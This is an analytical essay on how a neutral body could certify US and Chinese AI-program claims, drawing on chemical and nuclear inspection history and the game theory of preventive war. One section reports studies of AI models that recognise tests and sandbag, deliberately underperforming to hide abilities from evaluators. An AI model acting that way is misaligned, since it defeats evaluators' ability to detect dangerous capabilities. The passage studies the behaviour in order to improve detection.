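Syria is a test of whether more careful wording is enough. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships had carried the last of these out of the country by June 2014. The following month John Kerry, the American secretary of state, left out the word "declared" when he said on television that the deal had got "100 percent of the chemical weapons out".

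The OPCW set up a team to examine gaps in Syria's chemical weapons declaration. Syria kept amending the declaration, and for years the OPCW's Director-General told members that nobody could consider it accurate and complete. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible.

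After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities invited the inspectors in. In 2025 the OPCW said it had information that more than 100 places Assad had not declared might have been involved in chemical weapons work. Some of these leads may prove wrong. Experts from the old government revealed the existence of the 75 cylinders that later disappeared near Aleppo.

The OPCW avoided false assurance, but for a decade it could not find most of what was missing. In both Syria and Iraq, the largest disclosures came from insiders after a war, a defection or a change of government. A certifier that honestly answers "unable to conclude" may have to give the same answer for years.

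### How coverage limits a clean report

Inspectors can miss a breach by overlooking it at a place they visit or by never going there. Suppose they cover 40 per cent of the sites where a breach could be, and detect 80 per cent of breaches at the sites they cover. If a breach is equally likely to be at any site, their overall detection rate is

0.40 × 0.80 = 32 per cent

If State B again starts with a 20 per cent suspicion and the false-alarm rate is again 5 per cent, Bayes' rule puts the chance of a breach after a clean report at

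(0.20 × 0.68) ÷ (0.20 × 0.68 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.136 ÷ 0.896 = 15 per cent

All that work has lowered B's suspicion from 20 to 15 per cent. Other assumptions give these results:

| Sites covered | Detection at covered sites | Overall detection | Chance of a breach after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 80 per cent | 32 per cent | 15 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 100 per cent | 40 per cent | 14 per cent |
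| 80 per cent | 80 per cent | 64 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 40 per cent, all avoided by the cheat | 80 per cent | 0 | 21 per cent |

Inspecting twice as many sites would help a good deal more than perfecting inspections at the current ones, which would add little. Inspectorates are often tempted to improve existing inspections instead, because installing better cameras at a declared site is easier than searching for an undeclared one.

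The last row is closest to Iraq's case, where the enrichment plants were in places inspectors did not go. In that row, a clean report raises B's suspicion slightly, to 21 per cent, because a cheat always passes and an honest state occasionally fails. Covering 40 per cent of sites gives a 40 per cent chance of visiting the right one only if the cheat cannot tell which sites are covered. Some random visits to undeclared places would therefore be more useful than their number suggests.

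### Undeclared chips

The same calculation overstates how well chip tracking works. Koopmanschap and Barten's 2026 figures imply that researchers have traced 78 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips to their owners. If 80 per cent of breaches involving those chips were detected, overall detection would be 62 per cent, and a clean report would leave a 9 per cent chance of a breach.

But a cheat would use the chips that nobody had traced, and would not need many. If the certifier could account for all but 2 per cent of the 120,000 chips that A is thought to own, the missing 2,400 could complete a forbidden run of 10^24 operations in about 12 days, at the slower speed used earlier. A certificate reading "98 per cent of chips accounted for" would be accurate but would wrongly reassure many readers. A better certificate would state the largest violation possible with the missing chips in the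 period covered.

Detection rates at declared sites can also mislead, because engineers usually measure them against the kinds of cheating they have thought of. The training detectors that Kimpson reviewed in 2026, for example, were up to 98 per cent accurate, but only 43 per cent against some unfamiliar disguises. If B took 98 per cent as the detection rate, a clean certificate would lower its suspicion from 20 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If the true rate were 43 per cent, its suspicion should fall only to 13 per cent. A certifier should therefore have an independent team invent new disguises, and should publish its own detection rate against them.

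### Models that behave differently when tested

A test of an AI model also covers only part of what matters, since the model may behave differently in tests and in use. Iraq cooperated impeccably in the buildings that inspectors visited, and a model could do something similar if it could tell it was being tested. The second *International AI Safety Report*, a review written for governments and led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned in February 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. As a result, testers might miss dangerous abilities before a model's release.

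*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, describes an attempt to catch models that underperform on purpose. One team trained some models to do badly under certain conditions, and another team could not reliably tell them from ordinary ones. A little extra training on correct answers brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so using it as a test could lead to false accusations. Because the models were trained to underperform, the experiment is better evidence about how well the detection methods work than about how often models hide their abilities unprompted.

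The remedy also needs deeper access, because a certifier would have to alter a copy of A's model. In the double-blind pilot that Google DeepMind and its partners ran in August 2026, the evaluators only put questions to a model. The closed computers described earlier could in principle do the extra training without showing anyone the model, but A would have to agree to the training.

Repeating a test adds little reassurance when the method itself may be poor. Suppose a dangerous model has a 50 per cent chance of being able to recognise a certain type of test. If it can, it always hides its ability; if it can't, each test catches it 80 per cent of the time. A model that recognises one such test will recognise them all, so even ten tests catch it only about half the time. If the initial chance of danger is 20 per cent and the whole set of tests has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, ten clean results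 would still leave a 12 per cent chance of danger. Using different methods, such as examining the model's internal workings or recording its behaviour in ordinary use, helps more than repeating the same test.

Iraq's officials knew what they were hiding, but A might not know everything its own models can do. If a model conceals an ability from its developers, A could make an honest declaration, admit the certifier everywhere and still receive a clean certificate that is wrong. Penalties for lying would not prevent this. The certificate should state only that particular testers using particular methods did not find the ability, and it should lapse when better methods become available.

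## Which bodies could certify American and Chinese AI programs

No organisation has the job of checking American or Chinese claims about AI. The two governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but these achieved little. The Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent diplomats and political officials, and the discussion drifted to trade, as MacCarthy and Schonander explain in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), a Brookings Institution commentary. Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

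Talks on AI resumed in September 2026, at first within a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Both describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits", and neither quoted passage includes a way to verify the other side's claims.

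The incident channel is still mostly a plan. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what a warning would contain. By mid-November, no public statement had explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, called for reporting deadlines and for consequences when a country fails to report. These rules would give a certifier a role, because someone would have to judge whether a report was late or missing.

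Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump said afterwards that both wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That promise would be very hard to certify, since no instrument can show whether an officer thought about a machine's advice before approving it. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the AI dialogue's next exchange as scheduled for that month, but it is unclear whether the exchange took place.

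### What people in Washington and Beijing want

Most American specialists who favour the talks want to keep verification out of them for now. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, argues that binding agreements are probably impossible at present, and that each country should instead make its own systems safer for its own reasons and tell the other what it is doing. Sheehan writes that officials can't take each other's word for anything, but that after enough meetings they can tell whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. This is probably true, and it would reassure Americans who fear that Chinese engineers are careless, but it wouldn't help them detect a lie.

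MacCarthy and Schonander are more cautious still. They want a regular exchange of technical methods without bargaining, and would consider red lines only after the two governments had rebuilt some trust. The dialogue might eventually grow into a wider network of specialised officials, but they want any global forum to remain "rigidly non-regulatory".

Dong, at Tsinghua University, thinks checking AI should not wait for trust, just as Cold War arms control did not. Dong wants scientists from China, the United States, Europe and Singapore to start building checks that make trust less necessary. Outsiders would repeat the tests without seeing a model's parameters or a company's trade secrets. The checks would have to be continuous and jointly designed, because models change quickly and may behave differently when tested. In Dong's view, Beijing cannot separate an evaluation system built around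 closed American models from the interests of the companies that own them, and Washington is not much reassured by a safety pledge that no outsider has checked.

Shih and colleagues, whose joint paper has Chinese and Western authors, also see verification as a way to let the two countries cooperate on more things. They emphasize research on checking methods that both sides can trust, and they want officials and companies involved before a method is chosen. Neither Dong nor the joint paper commits the Chinese government to anything, but Dong's demand for independent checks is hard to reconcile with the common American assumption that China would reject them in principle.

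There is some American demand too. On 28 July 2026, according to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing the most advanced AI development. President Trump is a bigger obstacle. In Shenzhen, he opposed global regulation that could control or hold back AI, while Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

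### Six requirements

A certifier for these two countries would need six things:

- both governments must accept it, since either can keep its inspectors out;
- its staff must know enough about AI chips and models to tell a fault from a lie;
- its premises must be able to keep out the intelligence services of both countries;
- its staff and files need legal immunity, so that no court or police force can demand what they know;
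- neither government should be able to cut off its money;
- its leaders must be able to deliver an unwelcome answer and keep their jobs.

The money is probably the easiest to arrange. Suppose the certifier costs $200 million a year, roughly the size of the IAEA's regular budget for safeguards. An endowment that earned 4 per cent would have to be

$200 million ÷ 0.04 = $5 billion

That sum would buy about 167,000 chips at $30,000 each, the price implied by Baker and colleagues' estimate for replacing H100s. This is about 40 per cent more chips than State A owns in the invented case. The United States and China could afford it. Each could pay half at the start, so that neither could later punish an unfavourable report by withholding the next year's contribution.

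Protecting the leaders is harder. José Bustani, the first head of the OPCW, was trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention when the United States began a campaign to remove him. In April 2002, two years after re-electing him unanimously, the OPCW's members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal ruled the next year that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not get his job back. His fixed term had given him little protection. An AI treaty could require both rivals to consent before anyone dismissed the certifier's head, though either could then block the dismissal of a head who favoured it.

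### A new agency or the United Nations

A new treaty organisation modelled on the IAEA would meet more of these requirements than any other candidate, if the two governments would create it. The treaty could give the organisation's staff immunity, secure premises and rights of access. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement built around a coalition led by the United States and China. But the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade to negotiate and another four years to come into force, and Trump's opposition to global rules makes an early start unlikely.

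The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests suggests a way to save some of that time. The United States and China signed it but never ratified it, and it is still not in force. A preparatory commission in Vienna has nevertheless built a worldwide network of about 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, some of them in those two countries. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, but the commission cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect. An AI agency could likewise start with instruments that governments accepted voluntarily, but it too would be unable to send inspectors if it found something suspicious.

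An earlier test ban avoided inspections by covering less. In 1963 American negotiators wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the category that War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* says required intrusive verification. Both countries kept testing underground for decades. An AI agreement could also leave out whatever is hardest to check, but developers would then have a reason to shift their work to the activities it didn't cover.

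Existing UN bodies already have immunity and premises, but they have very few specialists in AI hardware and no right to enter a data centre. The UN's new scientific panel on AI only assesses published research, yet the United States was one of two countries that voted against appointing its 40 members in February 2026. The UN's funding isn't independent either, because the United States and China together pay about 42 per cent of its regular budget. Each also has a veto in the Security Council.

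The IAEA and the OPCW have experienced inspectors and laboratories that handle secret samples. They could train an AI inspectorate, but their treaties give them no authority over computing. China has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which it would like to base in Shanghai. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep this proposal separate from the bilateral talks. It is hard to imagine an American government sending details of its AI programs to an organisation in Shanghai.

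### Is Switzerland neutral enough?

Switzerland hosts dozens of international organisations, has experience granting them immunity, and hosted the 2024 AI talks between the United States and China. But its reputation for neutrality also helped Crypto AG, a Swiss company secretly owned by the CIA and West German intelligence, sell rigged encryption machines to foreign governments.

Crypto AG, a company based near Zug, Switzerland, made machines that governments used to encrypt their messages. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company. They had many of its machines use codes they could break, and the company continued selling to more than 100 countries. The German service left in the early 1990s and the CIA in 2018. The *Washington Post* and German and Swiss broadcasters revealed the ownership in 2020. Later that year, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that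 Switzerland's intelligence service had known about it since 1993.

China was not among Crypto's customers, but its officials will remember the case. The Swiss government did not set up the operation, and most of the company's employees seem to have known nothing about it. That makes the precedent worse for a certifier, because honest staff in a neutral country did not protect customers from a rigged design. A Swiss certifier would therefore have to let both rivals take its equipment apart, as they would with any other supplier's.

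Governments also disagree about how neutral Switzerland is. After it adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia in 2022, Moscow said it no longer considered the country neutral. China might conclude that Switzerland would side with the West in a crisis over Taiwan. The United States can also put economic pressure on Switzerland. In August 2025 it imposed a 39 per cent tariff on Swiss goods, and it did not agree to lower the rate to 15 per cent until November.

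### Singapore, chips and trade

Singapore has more practical experience with AI. Its AI Safety Institute supplied some of the secret questions for the double-blind test of a Google model in August 2026, and its government has good relations with both the United States and China. But it is small and depends heavily on trade. American warships use its naval base, and China is its largest trading partner in goods. In November 2016, customs officers in Hong Kong seized nine Singaporean armoured vehicles on their way home from exercises in Taiwan and kept them for about two months. A certifier in Singapore might have its equipment seized in a similar way after an unwelcome report.

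The United States also has leverage over Switzerland and Singapore through its export controls on advanced AI chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many of these chips most countries could buy, including these two. The Trump administration cancelled it before companies had to comply, but a later rule could still affect any neutral data centre with American chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power, according to AsiaOne. A neutral data centre that used American chips to check Chinese records might need an exemption, and Washington could stop the checks by refusing one.

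Such rules can change quickly. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Anthropic released a new model on 9 June 2026, received an American order three days later restricting foreign access to it, and withdrew it from the public. A certifier that relied on an American model to read logs or search for tampering could lose access to it just as quickly.

The certifier can't avoid the problem by using only Chinese chips, because an exact rerun may depend on using the same type of chip as the original work. Checking both countries would probably need chips from both, so the treaty should require each government to supply its own chips in advance, with spares, and forbid either from taking them back.

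Every country has something to gain or lose from the United States and China, so none is completely neutral. A host could still be acceptable if both had similar leverage over it and it could not change a certification result by itself. Singapore meets these conditions somewhat better than Switzerland because it depends more evenly on the two.

### National AI institutes

The people who know most about testing AI models work for companies or national institutes. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, in which the officials with the authority to give orders don't know how to test a model, and those who do know usually lack that authority.

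In the United States, most of the expertise is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Five leading developers have agreed to let it evaluate their models, but the arrangements are voluntary and it cannot block a release. It is also vulnerable to political pressure. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new director four days after he started, because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing evaluations. The Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret setting since 2024, so American officials know how to examine a company's model under strict secrecy. China has several ministries with an interest in AI safety and an emerging network of technical institutes, but no body with clear authority to evaluate its most advanced models.

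An international network of such institutes began in November 2024 without China. Admitting a Chinese member would be the obvious fix, but the two countries have unequal access to each other's models. Almost all of China's models are open, so anyone, including CAISI, can download and test them without permission, while Chinese institutes have no such access to the best American models. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos, whose hacking ability had alarmed governments. If the network began by testing open Chinese models, Beijing could reasonably object that only China's models were being examined.

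The institutes could begin by checking whether their test method gives consistent results. An American and a Chinese laboratory could each run the same test on a published model that both can download, without seeing the other's result, and then compare scores. If the scores disagreed, there would be no point in asking the laboratories to test a model that neither is allowed to copy. Sheehan warns that a technique for testing a dangerous ability may also help somebody build it, so the institutes would have to choose the test carefully.

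### Private auditors

Companies will soon have more outside auditors. On 29 September 2026 American companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before they know what to check against.

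These audits could produce useful evidence, but they will not reassure Beijing. No Chinese company is among the six, and auditors may hesitate to offend the company that hires them. They also lack immunity. An American court can order an auditor to hand over its files, and a 2017 Chinese law requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. In March 2023 Chinese police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for its clients, and detained five Chinese employees for about two years.

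Yet China has sometimes let American inspectors see sensitive files. For more than a decade it kept the US audit regulator from examining the work of accounting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. Under a 2020 American law, Chinese companies faced removal from US stock exchanges if this continued, and in 2022 the two sides reached an agreement. More than 30 American inspectors then spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong and found serious faults in seven of the eight audits they examined. So inspectors from one country can work on a rival's territory and report serious faults. But China had a strong reason to agree, because its companies would otherwise have lost access to American investors. Neither government currently faces a comparable penalty for refusing AI inspections.

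### Scientists without a government

Independent scientists have sometimes gained access that officials could not. In 1986, while the American and Soviet governments were still arguing about whether a nuclear test ban could be verified, an American environmental group made a private agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Within weeks, American seismologists were setting up instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Soviet officials made them switch the instruments off during some Soviet tests, so the project did not verify anything by itself, but it weakened the argument that the Soviet Union would never allow foreign monitoring equipment on its territory.

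The joint Safe AI Forum paper could lead to a similar project. A mixed team of its contributors might build one of the network taps or closed checking rooms that engineers have proposed, then invite specialists from both countries to break it. The results would be worth more than another design on paper. Scientists can show that an instrument works, but they should not be asked to keep a government's secrets or accuse it of cheating, because they have no immunity and those in China depend on state institutions for their jobs.

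### Inspectors from both sides

The two rivals could also choose the certifier's members themselves. The Korean armistice of 1953 used a version of this arrangement. It banned both sides from bringing in additional weapons and set up a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to check compliance. A country counted as neutral as long as its forces had not fought in Korea. The American-led side chose Sweden and Switzerland, while North Korea and China chose Poland and Czechoslovakia.

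The commission sent inspection teams to five ports of entry on each side. The Americans soon accused the North of bringing in aircraft by other routes and obstructing the inspectors, and they regarded the Polish and Czechoslovak members as spies. The four countries were evenly split, so they often could not agree on what the inspectors had found. In 1956 the American-led command made the teams leave the South, and they withdrew from the North as well. A year later the command announced that it would no longer observe the limit on new weapons, and in January 1958 American nuclear weapons arrived in South Korea. A few Swiss and Swedish officers are still at the border but have little left to inspect.

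The voting rules made a finding of breach unlikely from the start. Each camp chose two members and any finding needed three votes, so neither side could be found in breach unless a country it had chosen voted against it. A fifth member would break ties, but both sides would then concentrate their pressure on that country.

Brazil and Argentina had much more success. Both had secret enrichment programs under military governments. In 1991 they created a joint agency, ABACC, to account for all the nuclear material in both countries. It has about a hundred part-time inspectors, half from each country. Each country's inspectors check the other's sites, so each government gets its information from its own experts. Neither country has built a bomb, and the agency is still working 35 years later.

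ABACC is not the only reason Brazil and Argentina came to trust each other. Civilian presidents had replaced the generals by 1985, and they had shown each other their secret enrichment plants before ABACC existed. The United States and China have made no such gesture, and their rivalry is getting worse. Brazil and Argentina also brought in the IAEA, which checks the same material, so other countries don't have to wonder whether the two neighbours are covering for each other. Even under this arrangement, Brazil put panels around its new centrifuges in 2004 to hide them from IAEA inspectors, and after months of argument the IAEA settled for a partial view.

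The main advantage of using ABACC's method for AI is that Americans and Chinese would each believe their own inspectors. But each team would include people whose own government might want to sabotage the site, and UNSCOM's experience shows how readily a government uses such access. Managed access would therefore have to be much stricter than in Brazil. Inspectors would see seals, serial numbers and a final result, but no logs or wiring.

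### Does jointly watched equipment need a neutral host?

Equipment that both rivals have examined can do some of the neutral party's work. With Cankaya's three separately supplied sets of computers, for example, bribing a technician would not let a dishonest host change a failed check to a pass.

The host could still cut the power, arrest the staff or seize the machines. If the treaty counted every interruption as "unable to conclude", a country that interrupted a check on its own territory would not gain a clean certificate, and everybody would see that it had stopped the check. The rooms could therefore be in the United States and China, with one in each country for its own records. Each government would keep its most valuable data at home, and a government that closed its room would have to expect the other to do the same.

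A neutral place is more useful for tasks that machines can't do. Somebody has to decide whether a failed rerun was an accident, choose who may open sealed evidence, and keep the archive if one government withdraws. A small office in Geneva or Singapore could do this without holding a copy of a model. It would be a much less attractive target for spies than the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose, but the data centre would suit secret tests better because neither side would have to send its test to the other's territory.

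### What each candidate could certify first

No candidate meets all six requirements, but each could begin with a claim that suits its strengths:

| Candidate | Strongest point | Weakest point | A plausible first certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty agency | Legal immunity and rights of access | American opposition, and years of negotiation | The number of AI chips at every declared site, once a treaty exists |
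| UN bodies | Existing immunity and premises | Little skill in AI, and dependence on American and Chinese money | Each government filed its incident reports on time |
| Switzerland | Long experience as a host | Crypto AG, and doubts about its neutrality | Nobody has opened or changed the sealed records in its care |
| Singapore | Skill in testing, and ties to both rivals | Exposure to pressure from both | A named version of a model took an agreed test and got a stated score |
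| National AI institutes | The best testers in government | Political control, and no Chinese member in the network | Two laboratories got the same result from the same test |
| Private auditors | Access to companies | Payment by the companies, and no immunity | A company followed its own safety procedures |
| Independent scientists | Easiest for both governments to tolerate | No secure premises or immunity | A checking instrument works as its designers say |
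| Joint American-Chinese body | Each government believes its own inspectors | Deadlock and spying | The number of AI chips at one declared site in each country |

The joint chip count looks like the best first step for the two governments. They could each choose a civilian data centre whose location is already public, and send a mixed team with a chair from a third country. The inspectors would need to read serial numbers and attach seals, without accessing any models or logs. Independent scientists could test the seals beforehand, and the Swiss could keep the sealed list.

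Counting the chips at two sites would show whether visas arrived on time, whether the hosts tried to steer the team, and whether American and Chinese inspectors could sign a joint statement. If the inspectors could not agree on the number of chips in a room, neither government should trust them with a harder question. Even a correct count would not show what the chips were doing or how many others existed elsewhere.

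## Whether a certificate would stop an attack

All the work of counting chips, sealing records and guarding files would be wasted if State B attacked anyway. The case for a certifier rests on four premises:

- B would attack because it is unsure whether State A is keeping the rules, and for no other reason;
- a clean certificate makes B less unsure;
- B's leaders believe the certificate;
- the risk that remains is low enough for them to prefer waiting.

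How much a certificate reduces uncertainty depends mostly on the quality of the inspections. The other factors on the list depend on B, and inspectors can do little to change them.

### The risk at which an attack pays

Suppose that an attack would cost B 10, counting A's retaliation, and would prevent a loss of 100 if A is in breach. The units are arbitrary because only the ratio matters. If B puts the chance of a breach at *p*, waiting costs it 100*p* on average, so B does better by attacking when

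*p* > cost of attacking ÷ loss avoided = 10 ÷ 100 = 10 per cent

With a suspicion of 20 per cent, B would attack. By Bayes' rule, a clean certificate from a certifier that catches 80 per cent of breaches lowers the suspicion to 5 per cent, so B would wait. A clean report from inspectors who cover 40 per cent of the possible sites lowers it to 15 per cent, so B would still attack.

The threshold moves a great deal with the assumptions. If the attack might fail, the loss avoided shrinks in proportion:

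| Cost of attacking | Loss from a breach | Chance the attack works | An attack pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 10 | 100 | 50 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 50 | 100 | 100 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 per cent | 1 per cent |

A certificate that lowers B's suspicion from 20 to 5 per cent changes B's decision only if its threshold for attacking lies between those two figures. If the threshold is 50 per cent, B would not have attacked anyway, and if it is 1 per cent, B attacks despite the certificate. American and Chinese leaders could have a very high threshold, because attacking a nuclear power might be ruinous, or a very low one, because letting that power reach superintelligence first might also be ruinous if Hendrycks and his co-authors are right about what would follow.

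Attacks that cost B less have lower thresholds. If a cyberattack cost B only 1 and worked half the time, B would expect to gain from it whenever the chance of a breach was above 2 per cent. The same clean certificate might therefore deter B from a missile strike but still leave it with a reason to sabotage A's data centres.

The formula also assumes that B must attack now or not at all. If B could wait for the next certificate and still attack in time, it would have more reason to wait than these figures imply.

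### Hidden strength and future strength

War is destructive, so two governments that agreed on its likely outcome could usually find a settlement that left both better off than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives two main reasons why rational leaders might fail to reach one. They may have hidden information about their own strength and resolve, and a reason to bluff about it. Or one side may be unable to commit to keeping the settlement after it grows stronger.

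A certifier is well suited to the problem of hidden information, because a cheat would issue the same denials as an honest state. It can do much less about commitment. In Fearon's model of preventive war, B knows exactly how strong A is and how strong it will become. A's chance of winning a war is *p*₁ this year and *p*₂ from next year on, war costs B an amount *C*, and *δ* is the weight both sides give to next year compared with this one. B attacks now if

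*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *C*(1 − *δ*)²

Suppose the disputed good is worth 1 a year to whichever state holds it, the discount factor *δ* is 0.9, and war would reduce B's total by 0.5. A has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war this year and a 90 per cent chance from next year. If B fights now, it can expect a total of 4.5. If it waits, A can give it at most the whole good this year, and from next year A will be strong enough to demand 95 per cent. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.45 to B, so B fights. If A's chance of winning rose only to 55 per cent, waiting would be worth 4.6 and B would keep the peace. An inspector's report would change neither calculation, because B already knows everything in it.

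Fearon stresses that B in this model fears the peace it would have to accept later, not an attack by A. German leaders in 1914 worried that Russia's growing army would let Russia push harder in the Balkans. Russia could have promised restraint, but it would have had little reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. An accurate count of Russian divisions would probably have confirmed Germany's fears.

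Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, also thinks scholars have concentrated too much on hidden information, which explains long wars poorly. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two explanations to superintelligence and finds the commitment problem more serious. It puts the chance that a country which built superintelligence alone would become too strong for others to constrain at better than even. That is one person's guess, but B's leaders only have to find it plausible for the commitment problem to arise. The essay also warns that transparency could backfire, since B might discover that A was further ahead than B had thought.

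*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) gives more reason for hope. In Fearon's model A just grows stronger, whereas Debs and Monteiro observe that most large, rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment. If B can see the investment perfectly, A doesn't make it, because A knows that B would attack first. If A could invest in secret, it may be tempted to present B with a finished weapon, so B may strike without conclusive evidence. The victim could easily be innocent, because if the threat of attack deters most would-be cheats, most suspects are keeping the rules.

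An AI program fits both models. A forbidden training run is a deliberate investment that inspectors might find. But better algorithms would also strengthen A while it kept to the limit, and a certifier could confirm only that A was complying. Fearon mentions a remedy, in which the rising state gives up some of the sources of its new strength. A limit on training does this if it is tight enough and A cannot quickly abandon it.

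### Iraq in early 2003

The American-led invasion of Iraq is the clearest case of a government attacking despite what inspectors reported. In January 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, predicted that if Iraq actively helped, his staff could give credible assurance within a few months that it had no nuclear weapons program. According to the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, he called those months "a valuable investment in peace".

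The record of the UN Security Council's *4714th meeting* (2003) shows that by 7 March his inspectors had looked into each of the main accusations. They had concluded that the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably for rockets, not centrifuges, and that the documents about a purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. At the same meeting Hans Blix, whose inspectors covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles, said that resolving the main remaining questions would take "not … years, nor weeks, but months".

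Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, replied that in 1991 the IAEA had been days away from finding that Iraq had no nuclear program. He also argued that the real question was whether Iraq's leaders had decided to disarm, and that more inspectors or more time would not answer it.

Vice-President Dick Cheney went further on 16 March, saying in NBC News' *Interview with Vice-President Dick Cheney* (2003) that ElBaradei "frankly is wrong" and that the IAEA had consistently underestimated Iraq. Cheney expected Saddam Hussein to start rebuilding "as soon as the world is looking the other way", even if he gave up everything the next day. He argued that another 30 or 60 days of inspections would change nothing and that war would cost less now than in a year or two. Blix (2003) recalled in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* that the UN flew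 its international staff out on 18 March and that the war began the next day.

Almost every premise failed. American leaders did not consider themselves uncertain, did not believe the inspectors, and thought that even genuine disarmament would not last. Cheney's point about cost is Fearon's commitment problem. Officials may have had other reasons that they did not give on television, but then a certificate would have mattered even less.

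The case is not a fair test of whether a completely clean report would stop an attack, though, because only the nuclear findings were close to clean. Blix's staff had also compiled 167 pages of unresolved questions about other weapons, and Powell used them as evidence of Iraqi deceit. Other governments gave the inspectors more credit. Joschka Fischer, the German foreign minister, cited their progress as a reason not to fight. But Germany had no plans to attack Iraq, so its agreement with the inspectors did not prevent an attack.

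### The 2015 deal with Iran

Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran limited its uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The IAEA reported on the limits every quarter. Apart from two small overruns on heavy water in 2016, which Iran soon corrected, the reports showed it keeping its nuclear commitments. Donald Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the agreement on 8 May 2018.

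An American law also called for the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was carrying out the deal and that the relief from sanctions was proportionate to what Iran had given up. Trump certified this twice in 2017 but refused in October, saying the relief was out of proportion. The IAEA had not reported any new violation. Better inspections would not have addressed Trump's main complaints, which were that some of the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups.

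Leaving an agreement is a much less drastic step than bombing the other party, so this case is weaker evidence than Iraq about whether a certificate would stop an attack. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, and the bombing that started in 2025 hit a program that inspectors could no longer fully see. If the deal had survived, the attackers might have felt less need to act, or they might have acted when the limits expired.

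### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

Inspection did ease an American suspicion, formed by 1998, that a huge underground site at Kumchang-ri in North Korea was part of a secret nuclear program. The site was about 40 kilometres from the country's main nuclear centre, where North Korea had frozen its known program under a 1994 agreement. North Korea at first wanted $300 million for access. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, it accepted food instead and received 600,000 tons, worth about $300 million, after the inspection. The Arms Control Association reports that American officials insisted the food was purely humanitarian, though they also offered a potato-growing project.

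Fourteen Americans visited the North Korean tunnels in May 1999, according to the State Department account reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). After a tour with the official in charge, the team spent two days measuring and filming the tunnels, and crossed them several times at its own pace. Most of the tunnels were still bare rock, and the team found no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. A second team found the site unchanged a year later, according to Washington File's *Text* (2000).

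The visits probably helped to preserve the 1994 agreement for a few more years, but they are poor evidence that a neutral certifier would work. The inspectors worked for the US government, which was the party that needed reassurance, so it did not have to trust anyone else. North Korea also revealed little by letting them film an empty tunnel, whereas a working data centre contains many secrets.

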